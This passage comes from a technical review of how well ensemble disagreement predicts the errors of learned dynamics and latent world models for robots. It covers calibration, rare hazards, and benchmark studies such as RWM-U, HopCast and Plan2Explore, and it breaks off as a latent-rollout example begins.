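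In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) prove a related result for regression. Each of their models computes D random features of the input, and only its final layer is trained, on N records, with D larger than N. The average of infinitely many such models equals one infinitely wide model. The variance of the members' predictions is therefore their expected squared distance from that wide model's prediction, which measures how much a member's prediction would change with more capacity.

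If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1). With the same 1,000 records, increasing the number of features from 2,001 to 11,001 cuts the variance to a tenth and the disagreement to about a third. In this special case, the disagreement still varies between inputs as a Gaussian process's uncertainty does. With ReLU features, which are closer to ordinary networks, Dern and colleagues found that the disagreement and the Gaussian process's uncertainty differed substantially.

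### Measured uncertainty as data and networks grow

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested two properties that they expect of any good measure of epistemic uncertainty. It should fall as the training data grow, and it should rise as the network grows, because a more flexible network leaves more functions that fit the same data. Bayesian linear regression has both properties. With K uncorrelated input features, n records, noise variance σ² and prior variance σ₀² for each weight, its average epistemic variance is

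K / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

They trained ensembles of ten classifiers on three image datasets, using between 0.5 and 100 per cent of the available training data. Each larger training set contained the smaller ones. The networks had two hidden layers, with sizes from 128 and 64 units up to 2,048 and 1,024. Fellaji and colleagues then counted how often one step up in data or network size changed the average mutual information in the expected direction:

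| Dataset | More data, ordinary ensemble | More data, conflictual ensemble | Larger network, ordinary ensemble | Larger network, conflictual ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 100% | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 88% | 97% | 17% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 42% | 98% | 15% | 100% |

In the ordinary ensembles, uncertainty usually fell as the networks grew, although Fellaji and colleagues had expected it to rise. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the increases in dataset size also failed to reduce uncertainty. The researchers attribute this to training that approximates Bayesian inference poorly, but they do not explain why uncertainty fell in larger networks.

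Their remedy, the conflictual loss, gives each member a different class to favour. For the member that favours class c, the loss is

L_c = − Σ [ log P(y | x) + λ log P(c | x) ]

With λ = 0.05, this has the same effect as adding one invented example of class c for every 20 real records. Members with little data are pulled towards different answers, so they disagree.

The conflictual ensembles met both expectations almost every time, with similar or slightly better accuracy, but their greater disagreement did not consistently give better warnings. The AUC for recognising unfamiliar images rose from 0.69 to 0.74 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for those trained on MNIST. The AUC for recognising the ensemble's own mistakes fell on all three datasets, most clearly on SVHN, from 0.83 to 0.78.

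### What carries over to dynamics models

None of these experiments used a dynamics model. Fellaji and colleagues studied only classifiers, and so did Kirsch, apart from the small regression tests. The road-speed result and the theory from Dern and colleagues concern regression, which is closer than classification to predicting a next state, but neither involves actions or rollouts.

The measures also differ. Kirsch gives an approximate upper limit that relates mutual information to the variances used here, for members whose predictions are roughly Gaussian with similar noise:

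½ log(1 + variance of the means / average predicted variance)

This is about 0.80 on the ramp and 0.001 on the wet floor. It can fall because the means have moved closer together or because the predicted noise has grown, so a fall in a classifier's mutual information does not show that the means of a dynamics ensemble would converge.

A direct test would be to train dynamics ensembles of several widths on nested portions of one log, leaving out a region of states and actions, and then compare disagreement with true error inside that region, for single steps and for rollouts. The region must include some damaging transitions, because convergence on harmless details matters much less. The results should include both the ranking of inputs and the alarm rate at a fixed threshold, since the digit experiment shows that width can affect them differently.

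### Forcing the members to differ

The most direct remedy for members that generalize alike is the fixed random function that Osband and colleagues add to each member, described earlier. They prove that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this method draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of models that remain plausible given the data. This guarantee does not hold for deep networks. Even for linear models, the proof requires random functions drawn from the prior, noise of the right size in the training targets, and a matching penalty on the weights.

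The experiments tested whether agents explore. In one, an agent had to move right at every step of a long sequence to reach a reward, with a small penalty for each move. Ensembles of 20 networks solved the longest sequences only with the random functions. Pulling each member's weights back towards its own random starting values helped little, which fits the finding by Vieira and colleagues that different weights can produce the same predictions. The networks predicted future reward, and Osband and colleagues only suggest that the method might also work for dynamics models.

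Other methods vary the data or the architecture. Resampling gives each member different data, but Dern and colleagues cite several studies in which resampling harmed ensembles of large networks. Members with different architectures share fewer biases, though they still learn from the same log.

The three cases from the start show what such remedies can achieve.

**The robot has never visited the input.** Random functions can restore disagreement at the ledge. The designer has to choose their scale, and a larger scale increases disagreement both at the ledge and at unfamiliar places that are harmless. To produce a warning over the 30-centimetre hatch, the functions must also vary over distances that short. Even then, the members disagree about how far the robot will roll, and none predicts a fall unless the random functions include sudden drops.

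**The input is common, but the hazard has not yet occurred.** As noted earlier, the random functions have almost no effect here. Under the linear-Gaussian formula, if they differ at the grip with variance τ², the disagreement left after N lifts is

1 / √(N/σ² + 1/τ²)

After 1,000 clean lifts with σ = 0.1, the spread of the ensemble members' predictions is about 0.003 when the random functions have scale τ = 1. It is still about 0.003 when τ = 10, even though the spread before training was wide enough to include the 10-unit jump. The members agree because the data determine the average outcome, and the random functions never represented uncertainty about a second, rare outcome.

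The conflictual loss puts probability on an outcome missing from the log only if someone has defined "slip" as a class. With two members, one favouring "hold" and the other "slip", the second gives a slip a probability of 0.05/1.05, or 4.8 per cent, after training on only clean lifts. The ensemble's average is 2.4 per cent, which implies an expected loss of about 240 per lift instead of the true 10. Another million clean lifts would not change this estimate, because the loss in effect adds invented slips in proportion to the length of the log. A harmless grip would get the same estimate. Adding just one invented slip and one invented hold to the whole log, whatever its length, gives the simple count's estimate of 1/1,002.

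**The hazard has occurred a few times.** After one jump in 1,000 lifts, the fitted noise variance is 0.11. With that variance, the formula gives a disagreement of about 0.01, the same as resampling alone produces.

The members would have to assign different probabilities to the missing or rare jump to represent it. A designer could add the jump as a separate outcome and draw each member's probability from the Beta distribution that the count produces. After 1,000 clean lifts, the mean and standard deviation of these probabilities would both be about 0.001, so the members would disagree about the expected loss by roughly 10 per lift. That disagreement would reflect real ignorance about the hazard, but this method, like the count, covers only outcomes that the designer named in advance.

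## How well disagreement predicts model error

Errors that all members share limit what disagreement can reveal, but only measurements can show how large those errors are in practice. Researchers can use a simulator or a recorded log to compare an ensemble's disagreement with its actual prediction errors. Disagreement might be useful for ranking predictions by error, if it is higher where the error is larger, and for estimating the error, if its size matches the error's size.

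### Ranking and scale

Suppose the delivery robot's ensemble makes five predictions of the robot's position, and an engineer later measures how wrong each one was:

| Prediction | Disagreement, metres | Error, metres | Error divided by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.12 | 6 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.64 | 8 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures ranking. It replaces each number with its place in the order and compares the two orders. For n predictions without ties it is

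ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a prediction's two places. The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Here only B and C have swapped places, so Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

Coverage measures whether the predicted standard deviations are the right size. One-sigma coverage is the share of outcomes within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction, and two-sigma coverage is the share within two. If the errors are Gaussian and the predicted standard deviations are correct, these shares are 68 and 95 per cent. If the engineer in this example uses disagreement as the standard deviation, both shares are zero, because every error is at least three times the disagreement. Multiplying every disagreement by 5 would raise one-sigma coverage to 60 per cent and leave the ranking unchanged.

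Ranking predictions by disagreement is enough for a planner choosing the more predictable of two routes, but a robot that has to keep a safe distance from the ledge also needs the scale of the disagreement to match the scale of the error. For prediction E, two standard deviations would suggest a margin of 16 centimetres, but the prediction was wrong by 64 centimetres.

### Rank correlations on standard benchmarks

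Lu and colleagues measured how well the scores described earlier rank the model's errors on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. They used D4RL, a public collection of trajectories recorded under policies of different quality.

In one test, they trained an ensemble on data from one policy and measured its errors on data from other policies. In the other, they trained policies inside the model without an uncertainty penalty, picked the five whose predicted return most exceeded their real return, and rolled them out in the model. They then loaded each imagined state and action into the real simulator to find the true next state. This second test measures the model's errors where a policy has exploited it.

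| Score | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MOReL, maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| MOPO, maximum predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

All three scores rank errors usefully, but on HalfCheetah they did clearly worse where the policy had exploited the model. The policies in this test were trained without a disagreement penalty, so their training did not favor low disagreement. Training with a penalty might lead a policy toward errors that the penalty misses, and the test does not measure how well the scores would rank errors in that case.

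MOPO's score ignores disagreement, yet it did nearly as well as the others. This is probably because both simulators are deterministic, so a member's predicted variance mostly reflects model error. With real noise, as on the wet floor, the score would predict model error less well. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that research on these offline methods had so far used only deterministic environments.

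Two scores that compare the members' whole distributions did much worse. The variance of the log-likelihoods that the members assign to a sampled next state had a correlation of 0.13 on HalfCheetah data from other policies, and the divergence between one member's Gaussian and a combination of the rest had a correlation of 0.03. Lu and colleagues suspect that such scores are too sensitive to the quality of the predicted distributions. The spread of predicted variances, which singled out the grip after one jump, may have the same problem because it depends on the same estimates.

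In the same benchmark, the Pearson correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and model error, which is high only if error rises in proportion to the standard deviation, was between 0.52 and 0.64. Adding members sometimes improved the rank correlation but reduced the Pearson correlation, so an ensemble can get better at ranking errors while its disagreement becomes less proportional to their size.

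Errors often spiked and then subsided instead of building up steadily along a rollout, so Lu and colleagues also tested the scores as detectors of the largest 1 per cent of errors. The ensemble standard deviation had an AUC of 0.93, but its average precision (the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds) was only 0.25. Guessing would give an average precision of 0.01, so the score helps a great deal, but most of its alarms would still be false.

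When events are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of events and 5 per cent of ordinary steps. About 14 per cent of its alarms are correct if events make up one step in 100, but fewer than 2 per cent are correct if they make up one step in 1,000.

The scores detected unfamiliar inputs less well than they detected errors. The ensemble standard deviation had an AUC of 0.79 for the 10 per cent of inputs furthest from the training data, compared with 0.90 for the largest 10 per cent of errors. The ensemble could give very low uncertainty for inputs far from anything in the log. Lu and colleagues link this to networks that give distant inputs nearly the same internal features. They also see a benefit, since a model can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs and a policy can learn from those predictions. But disagreement is not a reliable way to tell when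 the robot has left the conditions covered by its training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* found that in image-based models, disagreement can fail even to rank errors correctly away from the data.

A good ranking may be enough for earning reward. Lu and colleagues used the ensemble standard deviation as a penalty, with rollouts of 20 steps and a weight that was adjusted automatically during training. With the same settings on every task, their method scored 43 per cent higher on average than MOPO, whose settings had been tuned for each task.

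### A four-legged robot's world model

The Robotic World Model (RWM), by Li, Krause and Hutter, is a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. From the robot's recent states and joint commands, it predicts 45 numbers, such as body speed and joint angles, 50 times a second. A later version, RWM-U, is an ensemble with five members. Policies train in RWM-U on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds, with the members' disagreement subtracted from the reward.

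Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt the model and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients matched those of the published code exactly. Singh then compared disagreement with error in the trained network the developers released, using ten recorded 20-second episodes, which yield 20 non-overlapping trajectories.

Disagreement ranked model errors very well, with a correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. However, errors grow along any rollout, so anything else that grows, such as the step count, will correlate with them. Disagreement ranked errors better than the step count did at every horizon from 8 steps upwards. With both the rollout and the step number held fixed, its correlation with error was 0.42. Disagreement therefore does help predict error, though less than the 0.90 correlation suggests.

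The scale was badly wrong, and became worse with distance:

| Steps predicted | One-sigma coverage (target 68%) | Factor by which disagreement was too small |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 31 |
| 368 | 3.6% | 42 |

In a follow-up, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), Singh explains why this matters for a penalty. If disagreement were always too small by the same factor, a larger penalty weight would correct it. But a weight that is right for one step leaves the penalty almost five times too small over 100 steps. Singh accepts in the first paper that a growing gap is not a failure if MOPO's penalty only has to reflect the error of each single step. Even by that standard, the penalty is too small, because disagreement is already smaller than the error at one step.

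### Where the shortfall comes from

When the ensemble predicts one step ahead, its members start from the true state, so no error has built up. Singh divided the mean squared error of these predictions by the squared error that the disagreement implied. This ratio is 1 for a calibrated ensemble. The comparison included ensembles that Singh trained, some with members that shared most of their layers, as in RWM-U, and others with fully independent members.

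| Ensemble of five | One-step squared-error ratio (95% interval) | One-sigma coverage at 100 steps, separate rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared layers | 174 (82 to 255) | 33% |
| Singh's models, shared layers | 7.6 (4.0 to 9.7) | 46% |
| Singh's models, independent members | 2.6 (1.6 to 2.9) | 60% |

If error shared by all members caused the released model's entire one-step shortfall, that error would be about 13 times as large as the members' disagreement. Independent members came closest to calibration, but their errors were also larger than their disagreement implied. The figures for Singh's own models come from only four trajectories. On 20 trajectories, coverage with separate rollouts was 42 per cent for models with shared layers and 48 per cent for ensembles of three independent members.

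Shared layers may partly explain why disagreement understates the model's error. In the released model, each of the five ensemble members shares 89 per cent of its parameters with the others, and all five read the same internal memory of past states. Replacing them with five independent networks halved the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps, but the independent ensemble also had 3.5 times as many parameters. With the sizes matched, the ratio fell by a factor of 1.8, an improvement too small for Singh to establish with so few trajectories.

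How the members are rolled out matters more at long horizons. The released evaluation code averages the five predictions at each step and gives the average to every member as its next input. Disagreement at step 100 therefore measures only how much the members' predictions differ for a single step from the same imagined history. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, as PETS does with TS∞, one-sigma coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent. The change closed three quarters of the gap between disagreement and error on a logarithmic scale. Singh did not test the scheme used in RWM-U's policy training, which follows a single member in each imagined environment.

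The members' predicted variances have a different fault. The code draws a random sample from a member's predicted Gaussian and trains on the sample's squared error. If ε is standard Gaussian noise and y the true outcome, the expected loss is

E[(μ + σε − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

The released loss is smallest when the predicted standard deviation, σ, is zero, however noisy the data are. The likelihood loss used by PETS prevents this. In a test with known noise, the released loss produced a standard deviation 22 times too small, while the likelihood loss produced one within 2 per cent of the true value. In the released model, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error.

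The RWM-U paper had taken the low values as a sign that the robot's motion contains little noise. RWM-U's penalty does not use the predicted variance, so the collapse does not directly harm it. But the collapse would disable MOPO's penalty and could keep Infoprop from stopping a rollout. The mistake seems uncommon, since only 1 of 13 related public repositories that Singh inspected can train the variance this way.

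### What the robot study leaves open

The study covers one simulated robot using one trotting gait on flat ground. The released model may have trained on the same ten episodes. Most importantly for hazards, the robot never falls in these episodes. The correlation of 0.90 therefore describes how well disagreement ranks errors in ordinary walking, and it could be much higher or lower for the steps that lead to a fall.

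Singh's first study trained no policies, so it doesn't show how much harm the wrong scale does. The follow-up trained policies and tested them in a separate physics model. In simulators whose members disagreed more than those of the released model, the same penalty led policies to end their imagined episodes immediately. A penalty weight that works with one ensemble can therefore fail badly with another.

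Better prediction did not guarantee better walking either. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released model on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the physics more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed.

### Correcting the scale with held-out data

If disagreement underestimates model error by a known factor, an engineer can correct it by multiplying by that factor. Singh fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. One-sigma coverage for the released model then came within ten percentage points of 68 per cent at every horizon. But two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was 84 per cent, short of the 95 per cent target, because very large errors were more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

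Singh's own models had a satisfactory coverage of 67 per cent at 100 steps, pooled over all the episodes they had not trained on. But only 72 of 180 separate checks, each on one held-out unit at one horizon, met the calibration standard. In the pooled figure, intervals that were too wide in some places offset intervals that were too narrow in others.

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, correct the whole predicted distribution instead of only its width. For each held-out transition, they calculate F, the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the one observed. If the model is calibrated, F is below 0.9 in 90 per cent of cases. They train a small function R to correct all the model's probabilities. If F is below 0.9 in only 70 per cent of cases, for example, R learns to replace 0.9 with 0.7. The planner then uses R(F)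 in place of F.

One test of recalibration used a store that orders perishable goods. A model of daily demand predicted sales, and a planner chose the orders. Recalibration reduced unmet demand from 5.4 to 2.8 per cent of the units shipped, while waste rose from 1.0 to 2.2 per cent. Unmet demand and waste together fell from 20,506 to 16,793 units. In a version of PETS, recalibration after every trial brought HalfCheetah close to its best possible reward in about 180,000 steps, half the data the original method needed.

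Despite these gains, a calibrated model may still be of little use. Malik and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated by assigning the same average probabilities to every transition. Such a model would make the same predictions at the ledge as in the middle of the floor. They also concede that an uncalibrated model can still lead to good decisions if it ranks the available actions correctly.

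*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) corrects predictions by looking up past errors. It trains one network to predict the next state and records how its rollouts deviate from the truth. It stores each error with the starting state, the current state and the step number as context. During a new rollout, a second network finds the stored contexts most similar to the present one. The average of their errors corrects the prediction, and the spread of their errors gives an interval around it.

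Shahid and Fleming compared HopCast with probabilistic ensembles on five simulated systems, each at three noise levels. They tested nine intervals, meant to contain 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent of outcomes. The calibration error is the sum of the squared differences between these targets and the observed shares:

| Method | Average calibration error | Typical gap per interval | Average interval width |
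|---|---|---|---|
| HopCast | 0.046 | 7 points | 9.0 |
| Ensemble, trajectory sampling | 0.075 | 9 points | 11.5 |
| Ensemble, only means carried forward | 0.21 | 15 points | 7.6 |
| Ensemble, one Gaussian refitted at each step | 0.68 | 27 points | 3.6 |

The three ensemble methods differ in how they carry uncertainty from one step to the next, and the table shows that this choice can matter more than the choice between an ensemble and HopCast. On one of the five systems, a model of a nerve cell, trajectory sampling was better calibrated than HopCast at every noise level. Adding members widened the ensembles' intervals only up to a point, so larger ensembles sometimes remained overconfident.

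HopCast did slightly better than the ensemble in PETS on two tasks and slightly worse on two others when it replaced that ensemble. It works only for rollouts no longer than those it trained on. It also needs relevant past errors to look up, but a robot that has never driven over a ledge has no record of how wrong its predictions are there.

### When one model is better than several

The ensemble in RWM-U was overconfident, but an ensemble can also be too cautious. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) compared an ensemble with a single autoregressive model on Hopper. An autoregressive model predicts the next state one component at a time, using each predicted component as an input for the later ones. It can therefore learn how the components depend on one another, for example that a joint's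 new angle constrains its new speed.

Benechehab and colleagues measured calibration by the largest gap between the predicted and observed shares of outcomes below any given point. On data from a policy of medium quality, the gap was 0.056 for the single model and 0.233 for the ensemble. The ensemble overestimated its own error, and they suggest this was because each member's predicted variance was already about right, so adding the disagreement between members made the total too large. This explanation fits a deterministic simulator, where the predicted variance already includes model error.

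They then trained policies in both models with MOPO, using the single model's predicted variance as the penalty and the best of three scores for the ensemble. On D4RL's scale, where 0 is an untrained agent and 100 a fully trained one, the results were:

| Training data | Single autoregressive model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 31 | 32 |
| Medium policy | 67 | 14 |
| Medium policy, with its training history | 71 | 29 |
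| Medium and expert policies | 64 | 32 |

A single calibrated model can therefore give a better policy than an ensemble. However, the evidence comes from one environment with three training runs per result, and two of the single model's scores have error margins of about 20 points. The single model was also less well calibrated than the ensemble when predicting ten steps ahead on three of the four datasets, and a single network's predicted variance is arbitrary where there are no data.

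### What average coverage leaves out

Suppose a model of the grip predicts ordinary lifts perfectly but gives the jump no probability. Jumps occur in one lift in 1,000, so each prediction interval loses at most 0.1 percentage points of coverage. The 95 per cent interval, for example, contains 94.9 per cent of outcomes. A tester would need roughly 200,000 lifts to distinguish that shortfall from chance, but only 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one jump. On the measure that Shahid and Fleming use, missing every jump adds about 0.000003 to the calibration error, whereas HopCast's average error is 0.046.

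Correcting the scale of the predicted uncertainty can remove evidence of a hazard. A Gaussian fitted to 1,000 lifts that include one jump has a standard deviation of 0.33, and 99.9 per cent of ordinary lifts fall within one standard deviation of the mean. A coverage test would therefore show that the predicted spread is far too wide. Multiplying the standard deviation by about 0.3 restores one-sigma coverage to 68 per cent, but it also returns the standard deviation to 0.1 and erases the only trace of the jump.

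The method from Malik and colleagues could not restore the jump either, because it adjusts probabilities regardless of where the outcomes lie. At 5 units above the mean, the fitted Gaussian's cumulative probability, F, is already 1 to more than 50 decimal places, and it is practically the same at 10 units or 1,000. The correction could at most reserve 0.1 per cent probability for outcomes beyond the usual range, but it could not place those outcomes near 10.

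Average coverage also doesn't show where the failures occur. If a robot spends 1 per cent of its time near the ledge and its prediction intervals there never contain the true outcome, average coverage is still 68 per cent when coverage everywhere else is 68.7 per cent.

Weather forecasters face the same difficulty with extreme rainfall. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that a forecast can be calibrated in the ordinary sense and still be unreliable for extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) likewise calls the usual notion of calibration "fairly weak", because it concerns only overall frequencies. Allen and colleagues propose checking two properties above a high threshold t:

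- Occurrence: the observed frequency of outcomes above t, divided by the average probability that the model gave them, should be close to 1.
- Severity: when an outcome does exceed t, the amount by which it does so should follow the predicted distribution.

With a threshold of 5 units, the Gaussian fitted after one jump fails the occurrence check by a factor of about 10^48, although its ordinary coverage looks merely conservative. A model that predicted the right number of falls from the ledge, but predicted that each would be only a few centimetres deep, would pass the occurrence check and fail the severity check.

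Both checks still need data. Conformal prediction, a common way to obtain intervals with guaranteed coverage, sets the width of an interval from the errors on a calibration set. For 99.9 per cent coverage, it needs at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the standard method returns an infinitely wide interval. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows this in simulations and proposes extrapolating from the largest observed errors to keep the intervals finite. That can work when extreme outcomes are a continuation of ordinary ones, but the jump in the grip example is not.

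### What a test for hazards would report

Testing whether disagreement predicts error at a hazard requires harmful transitions that the ensemble has not trained on, and the tester should report how many there are. For grip slips, the main result would compare the predicted probability of a slip with the observed frequency. Ten slips in 10,000 lifts give a 95 per cent interval for the true rate of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. That is enough to reject a model that predicts one slip in a million lifts, but not one whose predicted probability is off by half.

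For the ledge, the tester could use the test proposed earlier, which leaves a region out of the training data, and report coverage in that region separately from the rest of the floor. Singh's results suggest also reporting figures for each horizon and requiring disagreement to outperform simple signals that don't need an ensemble, such as the step count or the distance to the nearest recorded state. The test should also include actions that a planner chose using the model, since the ranking on HalfCheetah was weakest where a policy had exploited the model's errors.

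The test should also include ordinary transitions. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, the best strategy is to predict catastrophe every time. An arm that relied on a model predicting a slip on every lift would never pick anything up, yet the model would get a perfect score on a test made up only of slips.

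## Disagreement in latent world models

Most of the ensembles described so far predict physical quantities such as joint angles, and their disagreement tends to grow with their errors over a rollout. A robot that relies on a camera often doesn't have these quantities. It can instead use a latent world model, which learns to compress images into a representation and predicts how that representation will change. Disagreement can then indicate danger only if the representation continues to reflect the state of the real world.

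### How Dreamer-style models predict

Many latent world models follow Dreamer, which is built around a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the RSSM's state as a deterministic memory of earlier steps combined with a random variable. The models trained for *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) use 200 numbers for the memory and 30 for the random variable to represent a 64-by-64 image, which has 12,288 colour values.

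The RSSM can compute the next latent state s_t in two ways:

- The posterior, q(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), uses the previous state, the action and the new camera image o_t.
- The prior, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), has no image and must predict the state from the previous state and the action.

Training pulls the prior towards the posterior. It also fits a decoder, which reconstructs images from latent states, and a network that predicts rewards. During a rollout the model has no future images, so it applies the prior repeatedly. Dreamer trains its policy on the resulting states and their predicted rewards.

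### How Plan2Explore measures disagreement

An RSSM is a single model, so it has no members to compare. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a separate ensemble alongside it. Their method, Plan2Explore, uses five small networks that each take a latent state and an action and predict the encoder's features for the next image. The networks start from different weights and receive the data in different orders. Plan2Explore measures disagreement as the variance of the five predictions and rewards the agent for reaching states where it is high. After exploring without any task rewards, the agent almost matched a Dreamer agent that had received them throughout.

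Each network predicts only a mean, with a fixed variance, so disagreement shrinks to zero with enough data even if the environment is random, as Sekar and colleagues point out. The fixed variance also removes a sign of rare hazards. A PETS member that trained on a jump predicts more noise for the grip, but in a Plan2Explore network the jump can only shift the mean slightly.

In Plan2Explore, the RSSM generates the rollout and the five networks only score each step, whereas the members of PETS generate the rollouts themselves. The five networks never carry their own predictions forward, so differences between them cannot build up over time. Singh found that such build-up accounted for much of the useful spread in the four-legged robot's ensemble.

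### The extra assumption

If the five networks agree, they have probably learned the latent transition well. Treating their agreement as a sign of safety also assumes that the latent transition matches what would happen in the real environment. Berger and colleagues note that researchers usually take this assumption for granted.

Ensemble disagreement can fail in latent world models because the networks learn from the encoder's output instead of the true state. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a model that received an image of an unfamiliar maze. Its reconstruction put the agent and the goal in the right places but showed the walls of a maze from the training data. The error was present before the model predicted any steps, so every prediction was for the wrong maze.

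Ensemble disagreement can also fail during a rollout, because the networks score the imagined state and not the state the robot would really have reached. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a simulated car driving into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data. In the model's rollout, the car entered the region and then jumped to a safe place outside it. They conclude that a detector should score the transition, meaning the latent state together with the action, because the predicted state may look ordinary on its own. But a transition score can only flag the jump itself, because once the imagined car is back in a familiar place, its next transitions are familiar too.

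### Rollouts drawn back towards familiar states

Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement tracks the error that accumulates over a rollout. They trained RSSMs on four simulated tasks (cart-pole swing-up, cheetah running, walker running and one-legged hopping), using five random seeds per task and a million environment steps per run. They repeated the experiment with a version of the RSSM whose stochastic state consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each.

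For each run, they trained five one-step predictors and measured disagreement as the divergence between their predicted distributions. They picked ten familiar starting states, where disagreement was lowest, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it was highest. From each state they generated ten rollouts of 50 steps, which gave 500 rollouts for each task and type of start. A decoder converted the latent states into body positions. They then ran the same actions in the real simulator and measured the average distance between the predicted and true positions.

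The mismatch between the predicted body and the true one grew along the imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Yet disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. In the rollouts from unfamiliar states, it began high but quickly fell to the same level.

Selection may explain part of that fall, since states chosen for their extreme disagreement will often be followed by states with less. But selection would not make the physical error grow, and the low, flat disagreement from familiar states is a separate failure.

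To examine the rollouts more directly, Berger and colleagues projected the latent states from the best run on each task onto a plane. Rollouts that started from unfamiliar states curved back towards the paths that dominated the training data, as if attracted to them. By contrast, a probabilistic ensemble that predicted the physical state of a similar cheetah became unstable, and its disagreement rose. Berger and colleagues caution that this part of the study is qualitative and offers observations, not definitive findings. They have no formal account of the attraction but suspect that it comes from the way such models learn their latent space.

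The policy could also explain the plots, since a competent runner recovers from an awkward pose in reality too. The comparison with the simulator is stronger evidence because the gap still grows when the model and the simulator are given the same actions.

Across 1,000 random starting states in each of the five runs, the model also systematically predicted more reward for imagined rollouts than the same actions earned in the simulator. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received the real image at every step. The overestimate in imagined rollouts is consistent with drift towards familiar, successful behaviour, but model exploitation could also cause it, because the policy had learned to maximise reward in the same model.

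Latent disagreement can still help an agent learn. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to guide exploration and to exclude unreliable rollouts from policy training. The method outperformed earlier ones on driving, robot control, Atari games and maze navigation. Removing some bad rollouts can raise average performance even if the filter misses others.

### Where disagreement ranks latent errors

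*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, by Donna Vakalis, tests a different kind of model, PreJEPA. Five predictors with different random initializations shared one fixed image encoder and predicted the simulated cheetah's features five steps ahead. Vakalis compared their disagreement with the distance between the predicted features and the features the encoder produced from the actual outcome.

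This comparison produced the rank correlations given earlier: 0.678 (95 per cent interval 0.635 to 0.719) for the task policy's actions and 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080) for random ones. Under random actions, then, disagreement gave almost no information about which predictions were worse. A follow-up test varied the starting situation and the later actions separately. Disagreement ranked the predictions less accurately as either one moved away from the policy's usual behaviour.

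The predictions also showed part of the pattern described in *Biased Dreams*. The predicted outcomes of different actions lay closer together than the real outcomes, and they moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories. However, they did not meet all the criteria Vakalis had set in advance for an attractor.

If disagreement fails far from the data, an obvious remedy is to add a support score, which measures how far the latent features lie from the training data. An equal mix of the two improved the ranking slightly for PreJEPA, by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula unchanged to two other kinds of model, TD-MPC2, which learns partly from the task's rewards, and LeWorldModel, which learns only from video and actions:

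| Score | Correlation with error, TD-MPC2 | Correlation with error, LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and support score | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Support score only | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The mix did slightly worse than disagreement alone on both, and the 95 per cent intervals for the difference exclude zero. Designers should therefore retest such a correction before using it with a new model. The table also shows that disagreement ranked TD-MPC2's errors well over a mixture of usual and unusual conditions, so its failure under random actions in PreJEPA does not extend to all latent models.

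A small latent error can still be a large error in the quantity that matters. Vakalis changed the cheetah's actions and compared the predicted effect with the real one. In three LeWorldModels, the overall change in features was close to the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part encoding the cheetah's speed was almost at right angles to the true effect and about twice as large, so the models predicted the effect on speed worse than assuming no effect would have. PreJEPA's errors were less severe. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be a prediction that gets the walls, lighting and floor right but the robot's distance from the ledge wrong.

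### A crash that becomes a safe trajectory

Together, these results suggest how a latent ensemble could miss a hazard. Suppose the delivery robot plans a route over the ledge using a camera-based world model. With invented but plausible numbers, a 15-step rollout might look like this:

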